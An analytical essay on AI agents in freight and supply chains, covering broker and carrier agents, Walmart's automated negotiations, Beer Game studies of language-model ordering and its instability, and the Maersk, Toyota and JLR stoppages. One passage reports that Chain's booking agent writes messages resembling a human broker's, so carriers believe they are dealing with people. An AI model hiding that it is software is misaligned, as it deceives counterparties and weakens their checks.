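The evidence on service is weaker. C.H. Robinson analysed truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026 and found that those with AI-handled orders and appointments reached the market 11% faster on average, and on-time pickups were 7% better. The company calls these relationships statistically significant, but agents may have handled the simpler shipments, which would have gone more smoothly anyway. Amazon designed randomised trials of its buying software to avoid this problem. Carriers could provide another check on the missed-pickup figures, but the press release quotes only two C.H. Robinson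 executives.

Investors have doubted the company for opposite reasons. FreightWaves reported that by mid-December 2025, short sellers, who profit if a share price falls, had sold 6.47% of C.H. Robinson's freely traded shares, a relatively high proportion. The share price had risen 55.3% that year, and some investors evidently thought the enthusiasm for the company's AI had gone too far. Two months later, a former karaoke company promoted its own AI logistics platform, and C.H. Robinson's shares fell 15% in a day. Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'* (2026) attributes the wider fall in logistics shares to fear of competition from AI.

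Lee expects many companies that buy off-the-shelf AI tools to find them "nothing but a cost adder", because buyers pay for each use and may never save enough labour to cover the bill. C.H. Robinson employs 450 engineers and data scientists to build its own tools, a team few brokers could afford.

### When the other side has an agent too

Smaller brokers can buy agents from specialist companies such as Chain, whose agent collects offers from carriers, checks their credentials, negotiates a price and books the truck. The broker sets fixed limits on what the agent may do, and any negotiation that goes beyond them passes to an employee. Chain's chief revenue officer, Kevin Coomes, said in FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'* that early customers aim to automate 20–40% of their routine loads. They generally keep people in charge of valuable goods and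 hazardous materials.

Carriers may not know that they are bargaining with software. Chain's agent mostly sends emails and text messages written to resemble those of the broker's staff, and Coomes said that carriers "generally think they're dealing with the broker they've always dealt with". This affects oversight as well as honesty, because a carrier that thinks a person wrote the message may assume that someone has checked the details and check them less carefully itself.

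Carriers are getting agents of their own. Hey Bubba, a dispatch company that works with more than 2,000 fleets, is building one that can phone a broker, negotiate within the carrier's limits and book a load. The company's co-founder describes it in *Why the next generation of freight software will act, not just advise*, a largely promotional article, and argues that an agent could give a driver who owns a single truck some of the bargaining power of a large fleet. In *Truckstop.com launches AVA, the first voice-native AI carrier assistant*, Guthrie (2026) reports on a voice assistant meant to let drivers keep their attention on the road.

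A broker's agent could therefore negotiate with a carrier's agent. Suppose the broker's agent may pay up to $1,900 and the carrier's agent may accept $1,700 or more. They can settle anywhere in that range, and neither firm's guardrails determine where. If the carrier's minimum is instead $2,000, no deal is possible, and both agents should pass the load to a person. The guardrails protect each firm from a price it would reject, but they do not stop either agent from promising a delivery time that the truck cannot meet. Neither Chain's nor Hey Bubba's account includes results from negotiations between two agents, so the best evidence on how agents behave in them comes from simulated markets.

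Walmart has more experience with automated bargaining, but the Pactum agents that negotiate its smaller contracts mostly deal with people at its suppliers. A three-month pilot at Walmart Canada involved 89 suppliers and five buyers, and covered things the company uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the invited suppliers, against a target of 20%, according to ProcureCon, a trade event that quotes the *Harvard Business Review*.

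Later figures cover much more spending. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that Walmart International automated negotiations on over $7 billion of spending and gained at least 5% more value than traditional negotiations would have produced. "Automated negotiations" can include electronic auctions, so AI agents may not account for the whole gain. By July 2026, Walmart was using Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026).

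These are the buyer's gains. Unlike a saving from joint planning, a discount mostly moves money from the supplier to Walmart, though the supplier may still benefit if it gets something in return, such as faster payment. Pactum says 90% of suppliers called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had, but a supplier can find a negotiation easy and still get a poor deal. Even an interview promoting Pactum's approach in Procurement Magazine (2026) says that strategic suppliers and major contracts need human judgement.

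### Fraud, mistakes and legal responsibility

Thieves could target AI agents that can book trucks and release goods, but the agents may also help catch thieves. The freight broker Fura uses voice agents from a startup called Ten8.ai to negotiate rates and check for fraud. In *Fura Becomes the World's First AI-Powered Roll-Up Broker with Ten8.ai Agents* (2026), the startup's chief executive says the agents prevented three cases of theft or fraud in one month. He also says they raised margins by up to 77% "in specific cases", which does not indicate the average increase.

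Brokers also have a new legal reason to supervise how agents choose carriers. On May 14, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal trucking law does not protect brokers from state lawsuits over negligently hiring a carrier. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules freight brokers can be held liable* (2026) explains that the ruling removed a defence brokers had used against such claims. C.H. Robinson, which had hired the carrier in that case, added safety measures to its carrier checks within a week of the ruling, according to Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Sees Clarity in Montgomery Decision*. The court expects brokers to take "reasonable care" but did not define it, so a company cannot simply turn the standard into a rule for an agent to follow.

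In July 2026, a Texas jury awarded about $604 million over a March 2021 crash that killed a truck driver and three people in other vehicles. C.H. Robinson had hired the driver's carrier. The crash happened before the company built its first AI agent, and the reports do not connect it with AI. According to FreightWaves' *C.H Robinson hit with huge nuclear verdict in a post-Montgomery world*, the company argued that the carrier had a satisfactory federal safety rating and had safely delivered nearly 270 of its loads. The jury still assigned C.H. Robinson 23% of the blame. Truck News' *C.H. Robinson hit with $604 million nuclear verdict* explains that the jury also found the driver was in effect working for C.H. Robinson at the time, which made the company responsible for 68% of the award, or about $411 million. Chiem (2026) reports in *Transpo Tracker* that a judge has since confirmed the verdict.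 The company denies negligence and has said it will appeal.

An agent that selects carriers by their safety rating and delivery record might well have chosen this one too. The victims' lawyers also say that on the night of the crash, the driver told both the carrier and C.H. Robinson that he was too ill to keep driving. If a driver told a tracking agent this today, the agent would have to recognise that a routine delivery call had become an emergency and immediately reach someone with the authority to reschedule the load.

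## AI agents playing the Beer Game, a supply chain simulation

Freight companies' accounts of their AI agents usually cover one company at a time. Researchers have used simulations, especially the Beer Game, to study what might happen if every firm in a supply chain left its ordering to an agent. Business schools use this exercise from the 1960s to teach how sensible decisions by separate firms can destabilise a whole chain. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced every human player with a language model. The best agents ran the chain at far lower cost than students did on average, but their results varied widely between runs.

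### The game and the bullwhip effect

Four players run a supply chain for beer: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships what its customer has ordered, as far as stock allows, then decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain. The factory orders from its own production line. In Long and colleagues' version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer (a backlog) costs $1 a week.

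The players all try to keep the whole chain's costs low, but they cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer knows how much customers are buying. In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

Suppose each firm orders whatever its customer has just asked for, plus twice the latest change. This is a reasonable rule for a single firm. If deliveries take two weeks and demand has risen by four cases a week, the firm needs eight more cases on the way. For simplicity, assume that each order reaches the next firm at once:

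| Cases ordered by | Before the rise | Week of the rise | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Distributor | 4 | 112 | 0 | 24 |
| Factory | 4 | 328 | 0 | 72 |

Each firm triples the change it sees, so four extra cases in the shop become 324 extra cases at the factory. A week later, the retailer's order drops from 16 to 8. The wholesaler's rule gives 8 − 16 = −8, but the wholesaler cannot order a negative amount, so it orders nothing.

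This growth in swings is the bullwhip effect. Long and colleagues list several causes that earlier researchers identified in business: firms forecast from distorted orders, order in large batches, respond to price changes and ask for more than they need when goods are scarce. People also tend to forget about beer they have already ordered, and may order it again when the shelves are empty and a delivery is two weeks away. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that in experiments by Croson and Donohue in 2006, letting players see one another's stock reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

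### How the agents compared with students

Long and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams. In the best set-up, the agents averaged $652 a game, 80% below the students' average of $3,207. The agents in this 20-week game had two advantages that players of the classic game do not have: all four knew the current customer demand, and a spending cap limited their orders. They used a small Qwen model, listed as Qwen-3 4B in the main text but as Qwen2.5 3B in the detailed results. With neither advantage, the same model's costs were still 77% below the students' average.

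A few teams with very high costs pushed the students' average up. Of the 11 student teams counted, six spent less than $2,000 and three spent more than $6,000, while the median team spent $1,735. The researchers left out a twelfth team, whose costs reached $208,920. The Qwen agents' average cost was still lower than the $695.50 spent by the best student team. Without help, GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged $2,142, which is 33% below the students' average but higher than the median team's cost.

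Long and colleagues used a 25-week game to study reliability. The table gives results for the models without any help. Variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |

Only six student teams provide a comparison for this longer game, again after the researchers excluded one. Their median cost was about $3,530, so GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 did slightly worse than a typical team, and Qwen about matched the best one. (The paper gives the students' mean as $6,739, but the six results it lists average $6,239.)

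Customer demand, rules and instructions were the same in all 30 runs. A company that tried GPT-5 mini once might have seen a cost near $3,900 or above $8,600, and could not have known whether it was typical. Four of the same researchers were more optimistic in an earlier article for managers, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, which reported that the latest models "overcame the bullwhip effect".

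### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns a single run of the game, in which the factory's orders swing more from week to week than the retailer's do. Long and colleagues found that orders also differed between runs, and that these differences grew as they passed up the chain. They call this agent bullwhip. To measure it, they take one week, look at the same firm's order in every run and calculate the variance. They then divide by the variance for the firm one step closer to the customer:

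Ψₖ(t) = Var[qₖ(t)] / Var[qₖ₋₁(t)]

Here qₖ(t) is the order that firm k places in week t, and the variance is taken across runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when the ratio is above 1. For example, suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The wholesaler's orders lie four times as far from their average, so the ratio of variances is 16.

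Differences between runs can also grow over time at a single firm. The researchers measure this by dividing one week's variance by the previous week's. In 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, differences grew both over time and along the supply chain. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal. The agents did not become steadier with experience, even though they received feedback on their costs throughout.

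In these runs, customer demand still rose from four cases to eight, so the agents had a real change to respond to. To remove it, Long and colleagues repeated the experiment with customers buying exactly four cases every week. The logic follows from a standard way of splitting variance, where D is the path of customer demand:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term on the right is the variation that comes from demand, and the second is the variation that remains when demand is fixed. If demand never changes, the first term is zero, so any variation in the orders must come from the agents. The orders still vary, a little at the retailer and much more further up the chain and later in the game.

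This makes oversight harder for the firms furthest from the customer. A factory manager who receives a very large order cannot tell from the order alone whether people are drinking more beer or an agent two firms away has made an odd decision. The retailer's sales data would show which, but the factory does not have them in the Beer Game or in many real supply chains.

Long and colleagues also used a simplified mathematical model to work out how much an agent's small inconsistencies can grow. In the model, each firm aims to hold or have on order enough stock for θ weeks of forecast demand. It updates the forecast by giving a weight λ to the latest order. If customer demand varies at random, the variance of orders grows at each firm by a factor of at least

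Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

The rule in the worked example has θ = 2 and λ = 1, so Γ = 13. If a firm forecasts more cautiously, with λ = 0.2, Γ is about 2. Smoothing the forecast is therefore a good defence against swings in demand.

It is a weaker defence against an erratic agent. If an agent aims five cases too high one week and corrects itself the next, it orders five too many and then five too few. Each firm passes this disturbance up the chain and adds its own. If all four agents' errors have the same variance σ², the variance at the factory is at least 2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³), which is 30σ² when Γ is 2. Even if forecasts hardly respond to new orders and Γ falls almost to 1, it is still about 8σ². In this model the agents err independently and orders can be negative, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the size of the swings in practice.

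### Why taking a vote does not help

A common remedy for an unreliable language model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers for each order, and then with 100, but orders still varied widely between runs and some were extreme. Using the median answer gave similar results.

They explain that the model lacks a stable method for managing stock. It overreacts to backlogs and fails to account for beer already on its way, and a hundred answers from the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that made exactly the same mistake every time would produce identical runs. Some randomness must remain after the vote. If the model's answers split almost evenly between ordering eight cases and ordering 16, for instance, the winner can change from one run to the next.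 The two runs then have different amounts of stock, so the next week's votes respond to different situations and the runs diverge further.

A second opinion from the same model is therefore a poor check on a company's order. An employee who asks the agent to reconsider and gets the same number has learned little about whether it is right.

### Training and spending caps

Two remedies did work. One was to train the model further on simulated Beer Games with reinforcement learning. In each round of training, the model plays a group of games, and the method compares the costs that followed each order with the costs at the same point in the other games. It then adjusts the model to make the orders that led to lower costs more likely. The training games used random demand, and the researchers tested the trained model on the standard demand pattern.

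The other remedy was a guardrail. Each agent had a fixed budget, equal to twice total customer demand, and could not order more than the remaining money would buy. These are the results for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game, with approximate figures calculated from the percentages that Long and colleagues report:

| Set-up | Mean cost | Variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
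| Spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Training on the whole chain | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Training cut the mean cost by 40%, and the cap cut it by 22%. Both reduced variation by about the same amount. Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly. Even after training, the agents did not always order sensibly. The largest order in any run stayed below 100 cases, but customers never bought more than eight a week.

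The cap is much easier to introduce because it needs no training, and a company can apply it to a commercial model whose inner workings it cannot change. In the 20-week game, it lowered costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4, but only 3% for the Qwen model. The larger saving for Qwen in the 25-week game fits the finding that erratic orders build up over time, but the comparison is less certain because it is unclear which Qwen model played the shorter game.

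A total budget can still allow a single huge order. Customers in the 25-week game buy 184 cases, so if each case uses one unit of budget, each agent can order up to 368, twice that number. The factory's order of 328 in the worked example would have gone through, leaving it only 40 cases for the rest of the game, so the cap would have prevented only a second order that large. A weekly limit would catch such an order sooner, though it could also block a justified large order.

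The researchers could also set the budget with perfect knowledge of demand, which no real company has. If demand tripled in an emergency, a cap set at twice the expected amount would leave customers without goods they needed. Someone with the authority to raise the cap would have to notice in time. Each firm's cap also covers only its own agent, unlike the trading pauses that stock exchanges impose on a whole market.

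### When each firm trains its own agent

The successful training drew on all four firms. Separate companies would probably find it easier to train their own agents on their own costs, so Long and colleagues also tested training a separate model for each of the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Costs were higher than with the original, untrained Qwen model, and wide variation and extreme orders remained. Adding a spending cap helped, but separate training was still not a good substitute for the shared version.

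In a network of automated firms, companies could each improve their own agents in good faith and together leave the whole supply chain worse off. A company might not discover the problem beforehand, because it would normally test its new agent against its trading partners' past behaviour, and those partners may be retraining their agents too.

The cause of the failure is less clear. Long and colleagues say the successful training used system-wide costs. But they tried four ways of scoring the agents' orders, and the one that produced the $952 result scored each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it. The four firms used copies of a single model that had learned from the experience of all of them. Separate training may therefore have failed because each model's experience was too narrow, rather than because each firm pursued its own interest. A model trained at only one position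 also learns from a quarter as many decisions per game. If the four models learned at the same time, each was also adapting to neighbours that kept changing.

If narrow experience is the problem, firms would not have to agree on a common goal. They could all use a model that a software vendor had trained on the whole chain, and each agent would still need only its own firm's data to place orders. The vendor would need realistic cost figures from every firm, and carriers hesitate to give a joint planner that kind of information. A neutral trustee like NexTrust's could perhaps collect the figures. The firms would also depend on a single model, so they might all make the same mistake at once, a risk that Hadfield and Koh describe.

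### Better agents and shared information

A smarter agent can also worsen the supply chain's performance without any retraining. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared simpler models (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1) with stronger reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5). Each combination played 32 games of 20 rounds, with customer demand varying at random between zero and eight cases.

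All the teams showed the bullwhip effect, with order variance increasing by 74–82%. The agents also made the typical human mistake of giving too little weight to beer already on order. When all four firms used the stronger model, the chain's total cost fell from 751 to 487 with DeepSeek and from 642 to 567 with GPT. But when only the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory used the stronger model, that firm's costs fell while the chain's total cost was higher than with no upgrade. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the stronger agent applied its reasoning to a distorted signal and overreacted. Upgrading only the retailer, which sees real customer demand, brought modest improvements.

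The game gave each agent the goal of minimising its own costs. The behaviour the paper calls self-interested therefore shows what happens when agents follow such instructions, not that they are selfish by nature. Most companies would give their agents similar instructions.

Letting every agent see the others' stock and backlogs reduced the swings in orders for all four models. It also lowered costs, to 407 for the stronger DeepSeek model and 412 for GPT-5. However, only the agents that could see the whole chain were asked to make "globally optimal decisions", so some of the improvement may have come from that instruction.

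Long and colleagues got a different result. Sharing current customer demand helped every model, cutting GPT-5 mini's costs by 18% and Llama 4's by 25%. Sharing information about stock and incoming deliveries helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its fluctuations helped an older model, GPT-4o mini, a great deal, but the more advanced models did better with just the current figure. The studies used different models, demand patterns and instructions, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. A firm would therefore have reason to ask for a trial before disclosing its stock levels to rivals or customers.

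Small changes in wording can matter as much as information. When Long and colleagues told agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. In their detailed results for the 20-week game, the same change raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the Qwen model, although they describe the effect on advanced models as negligible. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' attitude to risk. Agents that put a high priority on avoiding shortages produced the largest bullwhip effect, while those that balanced shortages against storage costs produced the smallest. A shop might well tell its agent never to run out of stock, and its suppliers would bear much of the cost without seeing that instruction.

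### Does more autonomy lower costs?

Trumpler and colleagues used the Beer Game to test a way of measuring how independently an agent works. They count its tasks, the share it created itself (the initiative rate, IR) and the share on which it consulted someone (the consultation rate, CR). The autonomy score combines the two:

AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and a company can choose them to suit the risks involved. If an agent creates seven of its ten tasks and asks for advice on two, equal weights give 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.75.

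The researchers ran 240 ten-week games, changing one agent's instructions at a time. The instructions set one of five levels of autonomy, from leaving every decision to the user to working without any user involvement. An increase of 0.1 in the autonomy score was associated with a decrease of about €21 in the distributor's costs, which averaged €211, and an increase of about €7 in the retailer's costs, which averaged €157. The results for the factory and the wholesaler were not statistically significant.

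Trumpler and colleagues suggest allowing more autonomy upstream, where uncertainty is greater, and keeping closer human oversight of firms that deal directly with customers. The experiment only weakly supports that advice. The "user" was a simple function that approved every request, so consulting it could not have improved any decision. The retailer's lower costs at low autonomy must have come from something else, such as the different instructions. Retailers also met only 29% of demand on average, although their instructions set a target of 95%. Any link between autonomy and cost might disappear in a supply chain that performed better.

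The score could still be useful for monitoring. A company might want to know if an agent that used to consult staff on one order in five now does so on one in 50. But the score counts a consultation the same way whether the person reviews the order carefully or approves it automatically.

### From a four-firm game to real supply chains

The models in these experiments were small or are no longer the strongest available. In Long and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, so today's leading models might do much better. Size alone does not explain performance, since the small Qwen model easily beat GPT-5 mini. Newer agents still have trouble managing stock, however. In *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a business with 20 vending sites, four out of five AI agents did worse over 180 days than a fixed rule for ordering stock.

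It may be more useful to compare AI agents with fixed rules than with students. Long and colleagues point to earlier research in which experienced managers and students got similar results in the Beer Game, so using students is probably not a serious flaw. But large companies such as Amazon already order stock with specialised software. When Jiang and colleagues tried a simple formula that adjusts stock to recent demand, they found no significant bullwhip effect. They took this as a sign that formulas are poor imitations of people. For a company that only wants steady orders, the result is a reason to use the formula and keep the language model for work such as reading suppliers' emails.

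Real supply chains are also wider than the game's single line of four firms. A factory with 100 independent customers has some protection from swings in orders, because one customer's unusually large order will often coincide with another's small one. If the customers' errors are unrelated, total orders vary only a tenth as much, relative to their average, as one customer's orders do. The protection shrinks if many customers use the same model and it reacts in the same way to the same news. None of the experiments tested such a network, and they left out prices, competing suppliers and cancelled orders, which could calm the swings or make them worse.

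No person could step in either. In a real company, a planner who saw an order for 328 cases from a customer that usually takes four would probably call to check. Weekly ordering leaves time for that, but agents that reorder every few minutes would not. Companies can check for the problem before giving an agent control by replaying the same past demand 30 times and comparing the agent's orders across runs. But a firm can test only its own agent this way, and agent bullwhip is largest at firms several steps away from where the first odd order appeared. To test the whole chain, the firms would have to run their agents in a shared simulation organised by someone they all trust.

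## Stoppages at Maersk, Toyota and Jaguar Land Rover

In the Beer Game, agents may order badly but their software always runs, while software in real supply chains sometimes stops. Malware disabled the shipping line Maersk in 2017, a server fault halted Toyota's Japanese plants in 2023, and a cyberattack led the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down in 2025. No AI decision caused these stoppages, and all three companies still had large workforces. But each relied on software to order, ship or pay, and other companies suffered when that software stopped.

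### Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread to Maersk and other companies through MeDoc, accounting software used to file tax returns in Ukraine, according to Seatrade Maritime (2017). At Maersk, it mainly hit the container line, the port operator APM Terminals and the freight forwarder Damco.

Maersk contained the malware the following day, according to *World's biggest shipper* (2017), but recovery took much longer. The company could not take new orders for several days, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Maersk says June cyberattack will cost it up to $300 million*. Fox Business' *Maersk Posts Surprise Loss, Warns of Cyberattack Impact* reports that the shutdowns also affected several port terminals.

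The failure affected other firms through their cargo. A container ship carries goods for many companies, and terminal staff need records of who owns each container and where it goes next. Without those records, nobody knows which truck should collect a container. Staff improvised with Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes to get goods from ship to shore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). A spokeswoman said "there's no benchmark for this", so the company could not tell how well it had responded.

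Maersk's chief executive said business volumes fell for a couple of weeks in July, according to CBNME. The company estimated its own loss at $200–300 million, mostly in lost revenue. That estimate excludes losses to customers whose goods arrived late. Maersk could absorb the cost, since it still expected the container line to make an underlying profit of more than $1 billion that year.

### Toyota, 2023

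Toyota's plants stopped because of a server failure, not an attack. Toyota later explained that the servers that process its parts orders ran out of disk space during regular maintenance on Sunday 27 August 2023, while staff were deleting and reorganising old data. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way, so staff could not switch over to it.

Toyota's ordering system malfunctioned on Monday. According to the company, some plants stopped with the first shift on Tuesday, and all 28 lines at 14 plants had stopped by the evening shift. Staff moved the data to a larger server that day. Toyota planned to restart 25 lines on Wednesday morning and the rest with the second shift.

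A fault in one database stopped 14 Toyota plants because suppliers wait for orders before they deliver. Toyota made just-in-time production famous, in which factories keep few parts in stock and rely on frequent deliveries. It cancelled the first shift less than a day after the malfunction. Suppliers also lost about a day's orders, although their own systems were working.

Toyota's explanation mentions no attempt to order parts by hand and gives no estimate of the loss. TechRadar's *Toyota suffered a major outage after its servers ran out of storage* gives sales of more than 10 million vehicles in 2022 and cites a Reuters calculation that the Japanese plants make about a third of Toyota's output. Assuming 250 working days a year, each day of the stoppage meant roughly 13,000 fewer vehicles, some of which Toyota could have made up later through overtime.

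### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

JLR had a warning two months before its factories stopped. In June 2025, a hacker who sold access to compromised systems published an internal network address belonging to the company. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that JLR updated its software and rebuilt an ageing server used in manufacturing, but that a second group of hackers was already inside its systems. The article's sources identify the group as Russian, though investigators have not established whether the Russian state was involved.

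On 31 August, the group launched ransomware designed to encrypt both the main and the backup servers. Within hours, people at JLR chose to shut down its systems and halt production, probably to avoid something worse. Factories stopped in England, Slovakia, Brazil, China and India. Goldman and colleagues report that the shutdown kept the attackers from taking complete control.

Recovery took about 11 weeks:

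| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 September | JLR announces the attack and the shutdown |
| 25 September | More invoicing capacity; spare parts centre and vehicle sales system coming back |
| Week of 7 October | Automated payments to suppliers resume |
| 8 October | Engine and battery plants begin to restart, with vehicle lines to follow |
| Mid-November | Production back to normal |

JLR first restored the systems that handled money and spare parts, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). Customers could then get their cars repaired, and the company could sell vehicles it had already built. But it had reportedly lost track of some of those vehicles. The headline of Insurance Business' *We don't know where 40,000 new cars are* attributes this admission to JLR.

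The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents. It estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6–2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR bore over half the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The Centre's estimate excludes losses abroad and comes from a model that relies partly on anecdotal information.

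The loss estimate may also be too high. The model assumed production would recover in a straight line from 8 October until early January 2026, but it recovered about seven weeks sooner. A straight-line recovery loses half the normal output of the period it covers, so finishing seven weeks early saves about three and a half weeks of output. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put JLR's own loss at £108 million for each week without UK production, so the faster recovery would cut the company's modelled loss by nearly £400 million. Suppliers' losses would also fall, because the model used the same recovery date for them.

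JLR reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack in the quarter to September (JLR, 2025) and another £64 million in the next quarter (JLR, 2026). These sums exclude lost profit on cars it never built. Annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but JLR (2026) also blames US tariffs, the Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models.

### How the damage reached JLR's suppliers

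JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands of indirect ones. The hackers could stop work at these firms by attacking JLR alone. JLR stopped taking parts and its payment systems were down, so suppliers lost new orders while waiting for money they had already earned. By 11 September, four suppliers had temporarily laid off about 6,000 people, according to Newsio (2025). Others cut pay, and at least one took out a loan backed by personal assets.

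In the BBC's *JLR suppliers with 'days of cash' left*, an MP said some suppliers had only seven to ten days of money left. JLR held £3.0 billion in cash at the end of September, so the company at the centre of the network could survive a long stoppage much more easily than the small firms that supplied it.

Restarting production would not have solved the suppliers' problem immediately, because JLR normally pays 60 days after it receives an invoice. A supplier that delivered parts and sent an invoice on 8 October would have had to wait until 7 December for payment, while still paying for materials and wages. In October, JLR introduced a £500 million scheme that paid qualifying suppliers most of the money shortly after it placed an order. This brought payments forward by as much as 120 days, according to JLR (2025). The scheme began with the suppliers that JLR needed for the restart, so others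 had to wait.

### The government steps in

No public body had been watching the whole supply chain. On 17 September, a parliamentary committee asked JLR whether confidentiality clauses, including some in insurance policies, were stopping suppliers from describing their difficulties, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to Jaguar Land Rover on the approach to supplier confidentiality* (2025). JLR replied that such clauses were standard practice and that it was open to discussing any uncertainty with suppliers (Beyond the Vote, 2025). Government officials heard from suppliers at a trade association meeting on 19 September, almost three weeks after the attack.

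On 28 September, ministers announced a guarantee for a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion to JLR. The UK government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee* says the money would strengthen JLR's cash reserves so it could support its suppliers. The loan fell outside the usual risk limits of UK Export Finance, the agency that provided the guarantee. Letters released by the UK government (2025) show that the Business Secretary, Peter Kyle, therefore had to order the agency to proceed.

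Liam Byrne, who chaired the committee, said it was unclear how help would reach the suppliers' own suppliers, according to the BBC's *More government help might be needed for JLR, says MP*. Kyle argued that supporting JLR was faster than supporting lower-tier firms directly. He also said that JLR would decide when to draw on the loan, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025). At the end of March 2026, six months after the announcement, JLR had not drawn any of the loan.

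The guarantee may have helped anyway, by making JLR more willing to spend its own cash on suppliers. JLR's accounts don't show whether it did. Government cybersecurity experts also gave JLR daily support. The government had money, expertise and authority, but it depended on JLR to decide which suppliers to pay and when. In a trucking market, a government would have no single company to support this way.

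### Four sources of brittleness

The three stoppages came from different weaknesses, which call for different remedies. When firms share software, one fault can hit many of them at once. A single hub leaves many firms dependent on one company or system. Thin stocks leave little time before a missing delivery stops work, and when firms lose their manual fallback, people cannot do the job without the software.

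| Weakness | Maersk | Toyota | JLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software | Clear: malware came through a widely used tax program | Inside the company: main and backup servers shared one system | No evidence that it spread the damage |
| Single hub | Partly: many firms' cargo used its ships and terminals | Clear: one ordering system served 14 plants | Clear: suppliers depended on one customer |
| Thin stocks | Little evidence | Clear: some plants stopped within a day | Thin cash did more harm |
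| Lost manual fallback | Partly: staff kept some cargo moving | Possible: no manual ordering described | Partly: staff paid invoices but could not run production |

The Cyber Monitoring Centre contrasts JLR with two failures of shared software. The WannaCry malware spread from one organisation to another, and faulty CrowdStrike software disrupted thousands of firms simultaneously. JLR's suppliers would still have lost their customer even if they had all used different, perfectly secure software. To withstand the stoppage, they needed other customers or more cash. Maersk's customers, however, could in principle have moved to another shipping line, provided the same malware had not disabled it too.

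A network of automated firms could have both weaknesses if all its members bought their agents from one vendor and found trucks through one platform.

Extra stock protects a firm when its supplier fails, so it would have helped Toyota more than JLR. Toyota's ordering system was down for one or two days, and a plant with three days' worth of parts could probably have kept working. No carmaker could sensibly store enough parts for five weeks, and JLR could not have used them with its factories shut. Maher (2026) argues that the attack on JLR exposed every tier of a just-in-time network. But a firm needs cash when its customer fails, and larger stocks could have made things worse for JLR's suppliers by tying up money they needed for wages.

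Insurance can provide some of that cash, but policies covering another company's stoppage often have narrow terms. They may apply only to named companies, certain tiers of suppliers or certain causes, according to Insurance Business. A policy that covers a security breach might not cover a customer's decision to switch off its own systems as a precaution.

### What people could do by hand

People kept some work going at Maersk and JLR. Maersk's staff could move cargo with phones and paper because they knew the ports and whom to contact. JLR set up a help desk for suppliers and paid outstanding invoices manually until automated payments returned in October.

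Paying invoices is more practical to do by hand than running a car factory. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check and pay an invoice, a thousand invoices take about 167 hours, or one week's work for four or five people. Each payment helps even if hundreds of others are still waiting. But a car missing one essential part cannot leave the factory, so ordering most of the parts by hand does little for an assembly line.

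None of these cases shows employees losing the skills to do their jobs, which Bainbridge's argument predicts will happen to people who only monitor automated systems. Toyota's staff may never have had a manual way to order parts for 28 lines. Maersk's experience suggests that people can improvise well under pressure, although its business was still reduced for two weeks. More automation could make improvising harder. A freight broker that had replaced most of its staff with AI agents would have fewer people to call carriers, and those people might not know which carriers to call.

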